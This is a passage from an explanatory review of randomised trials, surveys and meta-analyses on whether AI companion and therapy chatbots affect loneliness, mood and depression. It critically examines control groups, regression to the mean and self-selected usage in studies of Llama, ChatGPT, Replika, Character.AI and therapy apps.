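| Mood after a chat (100-point scale) | Warm against cold | +2.53 points | 1.37 to 3.69 |
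| Emotional health after a month | Warm against cold | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | Warm against cold | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Emotional health after a month | Emotional against political topics | −0.06 SD | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (100-point scale) | Warm against cold | +5.83 points | 3.20 to 8.46 |

People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each chat, and the warm versions left them in a slightly better mood than the cold ones. This advantage seems to have faded, since mood after a warm chat declined by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 after a cold one. If the advantage averaged 2.5 points over the month, these rates imply that it fell from about 3.3 points at the first session to 1.8 at the twentieth. The fading is less certain than the advantage itself, because the decline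 was significant in one group but not in the other, which does not prove that the two declines differ.

The better mood did not lead to better health. The researchers combined questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social contact). By the end of the month, emotional health was practically the same with warm and cold versions, and any average advantage in social health is unlikely to exceed a tenth of a standard deviation.

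This is good evidence against the theory that companions improve lasting wellbeing by being warm, at least in the general public and at less than an hour a week. De Freitas and colleagues also compared AIs that differed in warmth, a companion and an unemotional assistant, but only over 15 minutes, so their result is compatible with this one. Memory made no detectable difference to health either, although users clearly noticed whether the AI remembered them. That weakens the objection that Sam, the chatbot that did no better than a diary, might have eased students' loneliness if it had remembered their conversations.

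The warm version made participants more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, and 93% of all participants said they had enjoyed the study. A company that judged its companion by satisfaction and demand would have concluded that the warm version was better for its users, even though their health was no better than with the cold one.

The researchers also looked for signs of dependency by tracking how much each participant liked the AI and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose. This is little evidence of dependency by itself, because about 25% of people would have fitted the pattern if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative, because chance drift should affect both groups equally. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the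 AI instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test for an increase).

### Emotional topics, politics and a single session

People who discussed emotional topics for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which would be about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation were 5. Because people were randomly assigned, natural recovery is unlikely to explain the gap. But we can't tell from this comparison whether emotional conversations made people feel worse or debating policy made them feel better.

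To find out which, the researchers used a parallel study of 1,506 people from the same Prolific pool who had only one session, lasting 30 to 40 minutes. About five weeks later, 1,303 of them answered the health questionnaires again. Compared with them, the people who had discussed politics for a month finished 0.09 standard deviations better on emotional health. The people who had discussed emotional topics finished only 0.01 better, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The researchers concluded that emotional conversations probably do no direct harm but take up time that people would have gained more from spending on something else.

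The numbers behind this conclusion contain an error. The first version of the paper reports a gain of 0.09 for the political group, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. The interval should be centred on the estimate, but its midpoint is about 0.17. The interval is probably wrong and the estimate right, because a gain of 0.17 would put the political group 0.16 ahead of the emotional group, whereas the randomised comparison found a gap of only 0.06. The printed interval is also much wider than the emotional group's (−0.04 to 0.07), although the groups were almost the same size. An interval as wide as the emotional group's, centred on 0.09, would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.15, so the gain would still be statistically significant.

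A larger problem is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session study or the month-long one. People who sign up for daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, even if both groups start with the same scores. The month-long group also answered questions every weekday and earned more money from the study. Suppose these differences alone raised the month-long group's emotional health by 0.08. The political conversations would then have added only 0.01, and the emotional ones would have done direct harm, lowering emotional health by 0.07. The gap between the two topics would be unchanged, and the data fit this explanation as well as they fit the researchers' own.

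The timing of the questionnaires adds to the doubt. The month-long group answered them in the same session as the last conversation, whereas the one-session group answered them weeks after talking to the AI. In the hobby-chat trial, people who discussed a problem were at a disadvantage right after the conversation, but the disadvantage disappeared within three weeks. The 0.06 gap could be a similar brief effect of the final chat rather than one that built up over the month. The one-session study found no lasting difference between emotional and political topics, but its questionnaires came too late to detect a brief one.

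The researchers say that a month of extensive AI use "conferred no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". This is well supported as a claim about warmth, but as a claim about using AI at all it depends on the comparison with the one-session group, where the people who discussed politics did benefit. Both studies drew participants from the same pool during the same spring, so the researchers could have randomly assigned each person to one session or twenty at little additional cost.

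Guingrich and Graziano's trial, by contrast, included a group that played word games instead of using a companion. But it had only 183 participants, too few to detect the small effects that matter in the British trial. A trial with this control group and the British trial's sample size would have come much closer to measuring the effect of a month with a companion.

### Nine versions of ChatGPT and a shared fall in loneliness

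The other month-long experiment came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, each combining one way of communicating with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or deliberately impersonal). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that resembles addiction.

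Loneliness fell in all the groups, and so did socialising with real people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a group that used no AI, holidays or the season could explain these changes, and they also mention regression to the mean. If the first questionnaire had fallen in a sociable holiday period, for example, people would have reported less socialising a month later with or without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether the chatbot comforted people or replaced some of their human company.

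An invented trial shows how little a shared change can reveal. Suppose that researchers randomly assign people to a text or voice chatbot, that average loneliness is 48 out of 100 in both groups at the start, and that it is 44 in both after a month. The trial has no group without AI, but the table shows where such a group might have finished:

| Cause of the change | Text | Voice | No AI (missing from the trial) | Effect of using AI |
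|---|---|---|---|---|
| The season, or answering the survey twice, lowered the scores | 44 | 44 | 44 | None |
| AI lowered loneliness | 44 | 44 | 48 | 4-point benefit |
| AI lowered loneliness in a month when it would have risen | 44 | 44 | 50 | 6-point benefit |
| AI slowed a recovery | 44 | 44 | 41 | 3-point harm |

The researchers would see only the text and voice columns, which are identical in every row. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the two 44s more precise but would not show which row was true. A difference between text and voice would not show this either. If voice users had finished at 43, the trial would show that voice was a point better than text, but both could still have done harm. If loneliness had risen to 52 in both groups, a critic could blame the chatbots, but without them it might have risen to 55.

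Random assignment still allowed Fang and colleagues to compare the nine kinds of chatbot with each other. The first version of their paper said that people were less lonely "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot", but the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

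The revised result is safer because the first version's estimates adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day. Participants chose their daily use after being assigned a chatbot, and it differed between the groups, so adjusting for it can undo the comparability that random assignment created. Suppose an engaging voice leads almost everyone to talk for ten minutes a day, while only the loneliest text users type for that long. Comparing voice and text users with equal daily use would then mean comparing ordinary voice users with unusually lonely text users. The voice would seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

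The lack of significant differences makes a large difference between text and voice unlikely, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good. About 327 people used each of the three modes, and their starting loneliness predicted their final loneliness very well, so the trial should have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of roughly 0.1 between two modes. It could have missed larger differences between particular pairs of the nine groups, because each group had only about 109 people.

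### When users choose their own dose

The result that attracted most attention was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. How much they used it was not randomly assigned. Bloomberg, Forbes and other outlets had already spread the idea that heavy use does harm when *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) critiqued the first version of the study's paper.

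Heavy use could have made people lonelier, but lonelier people could also have chosen to use the chatbot more. Something that happened during the month could also have caused both. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot every night and finished the month lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, because the break-up had not happened yet.

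In the trial of Limbic's app, heavier users instead improved faster, perhaps because they were already recovering. Selection could produce both results, since people who are getting lonelier may be more inclined to seek conversation. When users choose how much to use a chatbot or exercise, it can therefore appear helpful or harmful even if it has no effect.

Ophir and colleagues make this case with an invented participant who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and finishes at 22. They argue that the analysis would link his heavy use to a final score that is still high, without accounting for his improvement. This is mistaken because the analysis adjusted for starting scores, so it would effectively compare him with other people who started near 32. If they typically finished around 30, his 22 would count in the chatbot's favour.

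Their underlying worry is still justified. They recommend analysing how much each person changed, but whether that works better depends on why people use the chatbot heavily. According to the critique, the coefficient linking starting loneliness to final loneliness was 0.877 in the first version's analysis. Suppose this means that each additional point at the start predicts 0.877 additional points at the end, that heavy users start 4 points lonelier than light users, and that the chatbot has no effect.

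If the heavy users are always lonelier than other users, they will also finish 4 points lonelier. Adjusting for starting scores removes only about 3.5 points of that gap, and the remaining half point looks like harm from the chatbot. Comparing changes gives the right answer, because neither group changed. But if the heavy users happened to sign up in a bad week, regression to the mean will shrink the gap to about 3.5 points by itself. The adjusted analysis is then right, and comparing changes shows a half-point benefit that the chatbot did not provide. Real users are probably a mixture of both kinds, and researchers can't tell the proportions from the questionnaires.

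Ophir and colleagues also object to the reference group. The first version compared the other types of conversation with open-ended ones, in which people could talk about anything, including personal matters. They would have preferred impersonal conversation as the reference, since it works more like a placebo for personal conversation. That comparison would be clearer, but researchers can make it with the same data, because people were randomly assigned to all three types. It would also leave the more important gap, because the people assigned to impersonal conversation talked to ChatGPT too.

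Ophir and colleagues are less careful about benefit than about harm. They reject the correlation with heavy use, but write that the study's "main takeaway" should be that participants were less lonely afterwards, especially with the engaging voice. They add that this fits the long-standing clinical view that people benefit from expressing their feelings and being heard. But the fall in loneliness is a within-group change with no untreated group for comparison, and the advantage of the engaging voice did not hold in the revised version.

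They also point out that participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They reasonably doubt that so little use could make people much lonelier, and it is just as hard to believe that it made them much less lonely. They warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, particularly for vulnerable people and over periods longer than a month.

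Their best proposal is to randomly assign how long people use a chatbot, asking some to use it for five minutes a day and others for thirty. Researchers would then compare people by their assigned time, even if some ignored the request, because comparing them by actual time would bring back the original problem. The request would also have to change behaviour substantially. If the thirty-minute group averaged only eight minutes, the trial could easily miss a real effect of heavy use.

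If one of the assigned doses were zero, the trial would include a group that doesn't talk to an AI, which both month-long experiments lacked. This group would need to answer the same questionnaires on the same days as the others, so that the season and the surveys affected everyone equally. Many adults already use chatbots, so researchers might have to create the group by asking a random selection of users to stop.

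## Taking AI away, and following users without an experiment

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

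Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | 14-day group compared with one-day group (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | 0.016 |
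| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Loneliness fell by only 0.1 standard deviations, or one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The abstract describes the rise in time spent socialising as significant. The average rise over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day. Mood and broader wellbeing did not improve detectably during the two weeks or afterwards.

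When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the 14-day group said they had asked other people for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI can displace human contact even when people use it only for practical tasks. If so, the heaviest daily users should have had the most contact to regain, yet they benefited no more than lighter users. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

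### What quitting can and cannot show

A trial that gives people a new app, such as Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, measures the effect of starting to use it. Withdrawing AI instead measures its effect on people who chose it long ago and have built habits around it. The novelty has worn off for them, and random assignment still spreads natural recovery and seasonal changes evenly between the groups.

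The effect of stopping AI use may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Suppose a man has spent two years asking ChatGPT for help instead of his colleagues, and losing touch with them has made him 3 points lonelier. Two weeks without AI might reduce his loneliness by only 1 point. Withdrawal can also exaggerate the benefits of AI, because someone who depends on it may feel worse during two weeks without it than someone who never started.

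Everyone in the trial knew how long they had to abstain. People who believe that AI is isolating may expect to become more sociable without it, and then notice or report every additional conversation. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but hardly anyone would expect one day to change their social life. Mood didn't improve, which is some evidence against a general tendency to give favourable answers, but participants could have expected more company without expecting to be happier.

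The follow-up raises a similar doubt. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. ChatGPT records from 326 people showed no significant difference, but they were too variable to confirm or refute the self-reports. The lasting fall in loneliness could come from new habits that participants kept after they could use AI again, or from participants now thinking of themselves as less dependent on AI and more sociable.

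Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group appeared to have abstained as asked. However, people in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for abstaining, so they had a reason to hide any use of other assistants on their phones. Lapses would tend to make the effect of quitting look smaller.

The control group's bonus was only $5.71, which may be why 26% of its members left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Dropout alone could explain a difference of 0.10 only if the people who left the control group ended up about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, assuming that those who left the 14-day group were typical of it. A gap that large is possible, but the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for uneven dropout.

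The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who talks to a companion every night might well refuse. If AI relieves loneliness mainly for people like that, the trial left out most of those who would have been lonelier without it. Researchers could run a similar trial with companion users, but this one provides little evidence about them.

### When loneliness leads to the companion

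Most evidence on long-term companion users comes from surveys rather than experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026, and an earlier version was called *The Rise of AI Companions*.

About 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service. Their wellbeing was 0.48 points lower on a seven-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.70) than that of people who used it equally intensively for other reasons, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Yet people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher wellbeing.

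Neither link establishes what effect the chatbots had. The first could be reverse causation, with low wellbeing leading people to seek companionship. Users with few close friends or relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and such people tend to be less happy with or without an app. In an analysis that accounted for social networks instead of intensity of use, the gap shrank to 0.22 points. The link between intensive use and high wellbeing is just as uncertain, partly because the intensity scale includes an item about being proud to tell others about one's chatbot, which cheerful people may agree with more readily.

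Natural recovery can mislead researchers in both directions when they follow users over time. Suppose that 100 people download a companion app that has no effect on anyone, and that all of them score 60 on a loneliness scale. Half are lonely because of a passing trouble, such as a break-up, and will be back at 45 within six months. The other half will stay at 60. People who feel better mostly stop using the app, while those who are still lonely mostly continue:

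| Cause of loneliness | After six months | People | Loneliness at start | Loneliness after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Stopped using the app | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Passing | Still using it | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| Lasting | Stopped using the app | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Lasting | Still using it | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher who compares all 100 people's loneliness scores before and after will find that they fell by an average of 7.5 points, and may credit the app. Another researcher who compares current users with former ones will find averages of 57 and 48, and may blame the app for the 9-point gap. Adjusting for loneliness at the start won't change this gap, because everybody started at 60.

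The size of each bias depends on when researchers recruit people. Researchers who recruit users on the day they download the app will see most of the natural recovery, while those who recruit established users will miss much of it and find many people whose loneliness has lasted. The same problem affects Fang and colleagues' finding that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended their month lonelier.

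### A second survey a year later

*Living with AI Companions* used the second kind of recruitment. Every participant had used Character.AI for more than a month by the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. Much the same team ran the *Nature Human Behaviour* survey, with the same service and similar questions, so many of the participants may have taken part in both.

Among the 439 users who answered again about a year later, the researchers linked wellbeing to how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They adjusted for wellbeing and use at the first survey. People who were using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the second survey had wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower (interval 0.01 to 0.14). The links with companionship (0.06) and confiding (0.07) were about as small, and the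 one with confiding was not quite significant.

The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, but these figures link use and wellbeing measured in the same questionnaire. People who felt low that month might have used the chatbot more. Intensive use at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later (−0.03). Adding the indirect link through later use gives a total of about −0.06, which is the better estimate of any effect of early use.

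The researchers tested whether the timing mattered by simulating each person's use at points between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing weakened as simulated use became more like use at the first survey. This pattern would appear if current unhappiness led to current use, but also if chatbots had a harmful effect that wore off within months.

The explanation in the subtitle, that companions reduce wellbeing "through lower human interaction", has the same weakness. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey. Someone who had recently moved to a new city might spend less time with others, talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, even if the chatbot had not caused the drop in company.

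By the second survey, 108 people had stopped using chatbots. The main analysis counted their use as zero, so anyone who had recovered and quit would have strengthened the link between heavy use and low wellbeing, as in the invented example. Without these people, the link with intensive use was slightly stronger, at −0.12, so people quitting can't explain the link. But people who kept using chatbots may also have cut down as they felt better.

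Selective dropout accounts for some of the apparent decline in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. The first average includes all 1,182 original participants, and those who were happier at the start were less likely to return for the second survey.

### Comparing people with their usual selves

With more than two surveys, researchers can examine what changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. At any given survey, between 26% and 30% reported using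 chatbots socially, for example to get advice on life decisions or for company.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and more chatbot use also predicted greater isolation four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

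Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* is that emotional isolation shifts more easily than people's sense of connection. She expects any changes to be "relatively subtle".

Measurement error could also produce this difference. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, adjusting for earlier loneliness may not remove all of the lasting difference between heavy and light users, and the remainder then looks like harm from the chatbot. More of it remains when researchers use a single question, as Folk and Dunn did for emotional isolation, than with a broader questionnaire. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

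A within-person model removes one major source of error, lasting differences between people. It treats each person's score as their usual level plus a temporary deviation, and asks whether a person who uses a chatbot more than usual is later lonelier than usual. In its simplest form:

later deviation in loneliness = a × earlier deviation in loneliness + b × earlier deviation in chatbot use + other influences.

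Here *a* is how much of an unusually lonely spell normally carries over to the next survey, and *b* is the link between chatbot use and later loneliness. If *a* is 0.4, a person who is 10 points lonelier than usual should be only 4 points lonelier than usual at the next survey. The calculation therefore accounts for regression towards the person's own average. It also removes the effects of poverty, a lasting disability or a gloomy way of answering questionnaires, provided that those effects are the same in every survey.

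Temporary troubles, and differences in how long they last, can still distort the comparison. Suppose that every bad spell makes people 10 points lonelier than usual. By the next survey, half of the spells are over and the other half still leave people 8 points lonelier than usual, for an average of 4 points. Now suppose that 60% of people in long spells turn to a chatbot, perhaps because their friends have grown tired of the subject, compared with 20% of people in short ones. At the next survey, chatbot users will average 6 points lonelier than usual and the others 2.7, even if the chatbot had no effect.

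Folk and Dunn asked about events such as break-ups and moves, and found that these events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use. This makes such events a less likely explanation, but a list of events may not capture gradual changes, such as a marriage slowly becoming less affectionate.

A study lasting a year or more can give the opposite result for a different technology. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied a within-person model to four surveys of 1,923 older Dutch adults over about a decade. More social internet use predicted slightly less loneliness later (−0.07), and loneliness did not predict internet use. These adults mostly used the internet to connect with other people, so the result may not apply to AI companions.

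Within-person models also need a lot of data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, but the within-person model did not reach a stable solution, so the researchers relied on a simpler one that mixes changes within people with lasting differences between them. In that model, students who felt more supported by AI were later less lonely but also more anxious about socialising, which in turn predicted loneliness.

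### Matching Replika users with other people

Researchers can also compare companion users with similar people who don't use companions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), using posts on the discussion site Reddit. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. One comparison group had posted about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants, and the other had posted in general forums about films or cute animals.

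The researchers estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being a Replika user given how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they had expressed. They then compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 users of voice assistants and 6,770 general users. Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness.

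Replika users' language about loneliness increased relative to both comparison groups (effect sizes of 0.19 and 0.14), as did their language about suicidal thoughts (0.12 and 0.19). Yuan and colleagues checked these results with a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. If Replika users had always written more about loneliness, that constant gap would cancel out.

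But the Replika users' language about loneliness barely changed. It reportedly rose by about 3%, while it fell by 47% among voice-assistant users and 30% among general users (these appear to be proportional changes). Almost all of the apparent harm therefore comes from the decline in the comparison groups.

Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Suppose that in the long run 6% of Replika users' posts express loneliness, compared with 2% of film fans' posts. A researcher matches people from both groups who were at 5% last year. These Replika users were slightly less lonely than usual for their group, while the film fans had an unusually lonely year. With a correlation of 0.7 between years, the formula from the first section predicts 5.3% for the Replika users next year and 4.1% for the film fans. Replika would seem to have made people lonelier even if it had no effect.

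Subtracting the groups' earlier scores does not help, because those scores were equal. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends before the Replika users' first posts. But matching people on their average over a year can create parallel trends in that year, and each group can still drift back towards its own mean in the next.

The matching was also imperfect. The largest remaining difference between the groups on any characteristic was 0.23 standard deviations, which is within the usual limit of 0.25 but larger than either effect on loneliness. Matching on Reddit posts can't make people alike in things they never wrote about, such as a partner moving out the week before. The researchers also collected people's entire posting histories, so some of the later language about loneliness may come from the Replika forums, where members discuss why they wanted a companion.

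A better comparison group might be people who joined the Replika forums a year or two later. They would come from much the same population as the earlier users, so both groups should regress towards a similar mean. But one person could have started in March, while another waited until the following spring, because the first had just become lonelier.

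## The trials compared by what their control group received

Randomised trials avoid the matching problem in the Reddit study, but their results depend heavily on what the control group receives. In the table, "time" means everything that changes scores without an intervention: natural recovery, regression to the mean, adaptation and the effect of answering questionnaires. "Attention" covers reminders, contact with researchers and the feeling of being looked after.

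| Product | Length | Control group | Rules out | Leaves in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika (student survey) | One survey | None | Nothing | Everything | 3% said it had stopped a suicide attempt |
| Therabot | 4 weeks, follow-up at 8 | Waiting list | Time | Expectancy, attention | 3.5 points better on the PHQ-9 at 4 weeks |
| Flourish | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Time | Expectancy, attention | Positive feelings better by 0.33, no effect on depression |
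| Kai | 12 weeks | Waiting list | Time | Expectancy, attention | 1.9 points better on the PHQ-9 |
| Kai | 12 weeks | Group therapy | Time, some attention | Format, availability | 0.7 points better on the PHQ-9 |
| ChatMind | 3 weeks | Nothing until the end | Time | Expectancy, attention | 2.7 points better on the PHQ-9 |
| ChatMind | 3 weeks | ChatGPT | Time, talking to an AI | Uneven use | 0.2 points better, not significant |
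| Woebot | 2 weeks | E-book | Time | Attention, uneven dropout | 2.5 points better on the PHQ-9 |
| Fido | 2 weeks | Self-help book | Time, similar exercises | Whether either helped | No detectable difference |
| Limbic Care | 6 weeks | Workbook | Time, the same course | Whether either helped | No difference |
| CT-152 | 6 weeks | Sham app | Time, most expectancy | Lessons, longer use | 1.8 points better on the MADRS, just short of significance |
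| Jessie | 15 minutes | Limited chatbot | Time, using a chatbot | Expectancy | 9.2 points out of 100 less lonely |
| Jessie | 1 week | Questionnaires only | Time | Expectancy, attention | Less lonely after each chat, but not before the next |
| Sam | 2 weeks | One-sentence diary | Time, a daily task | Effort, expectancy | No difference in loneliness |
| Replika | 3 weeks | Word games | Time, routine, attention | Expectancy | No significant difference in loneliness |
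| Replika (severely lonely students) | Up to 5 months | Campus events and counselling | Time | Structured plan, academic help | Less lonely |
| GPT-4o's advice | 20 minutes | Chat about a hobby | Time, a pleasant chat | Whether either helped | No difference after 2 to 3 weeks |
| Llama, made warmer | 4 weeks | Llama, made colder | Time, using an AI | Whether either helped | No difference in emotional health |
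| ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Time, using an AI | Whether any version helped | No significant differences |
| Two weeks without AI | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Time | Expectancy, uneven dropout | Less lonely by 0.10 |

Chatbots lowered depression most clearly when the control group got nothing. When the control group had something else to do, most trials found little or no difference. But the trials that found a benefit for depression also tested therapy chatbots on distressed people. Most of the companion trials measured loneliness in students or the general public, and people with little distress have little room to improve, whatever the control group does.

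Two trials avoid this problem because each compared one chatbot with two control groups. On the PHQ-9, ChatMind's advantage was smaller over ChatGPT than over no intervention, and Kai's was smaller over group therapy than over the waiting list. Within each trial, both comparisons involved the same chatbot, recruitment and study period, so the difference between them comes from the control groups or from chance. However, a control activity reduces the chatbot's advantage only if the activity itself helps participants, and group therapy did no better than the waiting list for anxiety.

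Companions reduced loneliness within minutes, but no trial in a general sample found that the relief lasted from one day to the next. A trial of severely lonely students did, but its control group was one of the least evenly matched.

### Eleven kinds of control group

Researchers often describe a control group only as "active" or as "treatment as usual". "Treatment as usual" can mean anything from permission to look for help elsewhere to a course of medication and psychotherapy. *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines eleven types of control to make such labels more precise. The types differ in whether the control is meant to be therapeutic, how intensive it is, whether that intensity matches the tested app's, whether participants are likely to expect as much from it as from the app, and whether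 both groups receive it. The paper also grades the strength of each comparison from class V (weakest) to class I (strongest).

| Type of control | Example | Class | Closest case above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Waiting list | V | Therabot |
| Minimal placebo | List-making app, against a meditation app | IV | Sam's diary group |
| Active placebo | App with a similar but supposedly inactive exercise | III | CT-152's sham |
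| Minimal treatment as usual | Referral to local clinicians | IV | Flourish's campus support |
| Active treatment as usual | Antidepressants for both groups | III | CT-152's antidepressants |
| Minimal app | App that only gives information | III | Woebot's e-book |
| Dismantling design | Same app with one component removed | I, for that component | Llama made colder |
| Additive design | Existing programme, to which the other group adds a component | I, for that component | Llama without memory |
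| Comparable app | Another app of similar intensity | I | ChatGPT, against ChatMind |
| Other treatment without an app | Weekend retreat | II | Kai's group therapy |
| Front-line treatment without an app | CBT guided by a clinician | I | None |

Goldberg and colleagues did not classify these trials, so the matches in the last column are approximate. Some trials, such as the CT-152 trial, fit two types. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy and suggest, for example, that a placebo not matched to the tested app's intensity and expectancy should count as a minimal placebo or even as no treatment.

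A waiting list can be reasonable for a first test, so not every trial needs a class I control. Stronger controls tend to leave smaller differences, and a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large.

The classes rank controls by how impressive it would be to beat them, so they are a poor guide to interpreting ties. Limbic's app tied with a workbook that would probably count as a class I control. That tie is harder to interpret than a tie with a waiting list, which is in class V, would have been.

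Most trials of mental health apps use the weaker types of control group. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) examined 169 trials with 167 comparison groups. Of these groups, 60 were on waiting lists, 23 got usual care and 20 got no intervention, together 62%. The reviewers also counted how many of 34 therapeutic techniques, such as relaxation or problem-solving, each group received. App groups received an average of 6.8 and comparison groups 0.7.

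Few trials use both active and passive controls, as ChatMind's did. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (2026), a review of self-guided apps, found that of 110 trials, 58% used only passive controls, 35% used one active control, and five combined an active control with a passive one.

No equivalent count exists yet for chatbots built on large language models, but Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for one, *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*. They will record which control each study used, whether its researchers justified that control, and whether it dealt adequately with both the placebo response and the placebo effect. They had not begun screening studies when they submitted the plan, which appeared in March 2026, and no results seem to have been published since.

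Druart and colleagues also plan to compare how often studies with different controls report a positive result. This could mislead, because a study can miss significance due to either a strong control or too few participants. Comparing effect sizes would be more informative.

### An average benefit of about 0.3

Four recent meta-analyses combine different sets of chatbot trials. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest, covering 39 trials with any kind of participant and any control group. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes only trials of CBT chatbots for adults with at least mild symptoms. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers adolescents and adults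 up to about 39, and *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers chatbots that write their own replies.

| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety | Does the type of control matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) | No significant difference |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | No significant difference |
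| Feng and colleagues | 31 (26 pooled) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) | Yes, smaller effects against active controls |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | No significant difference |

These are between-group effect sizes at the end of treatment, with confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot. An effect of 0.31 is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. The reviews share many trials, including Therabot's and Fido's, so they do not independently confirm each other's finding that chatbots help on average.

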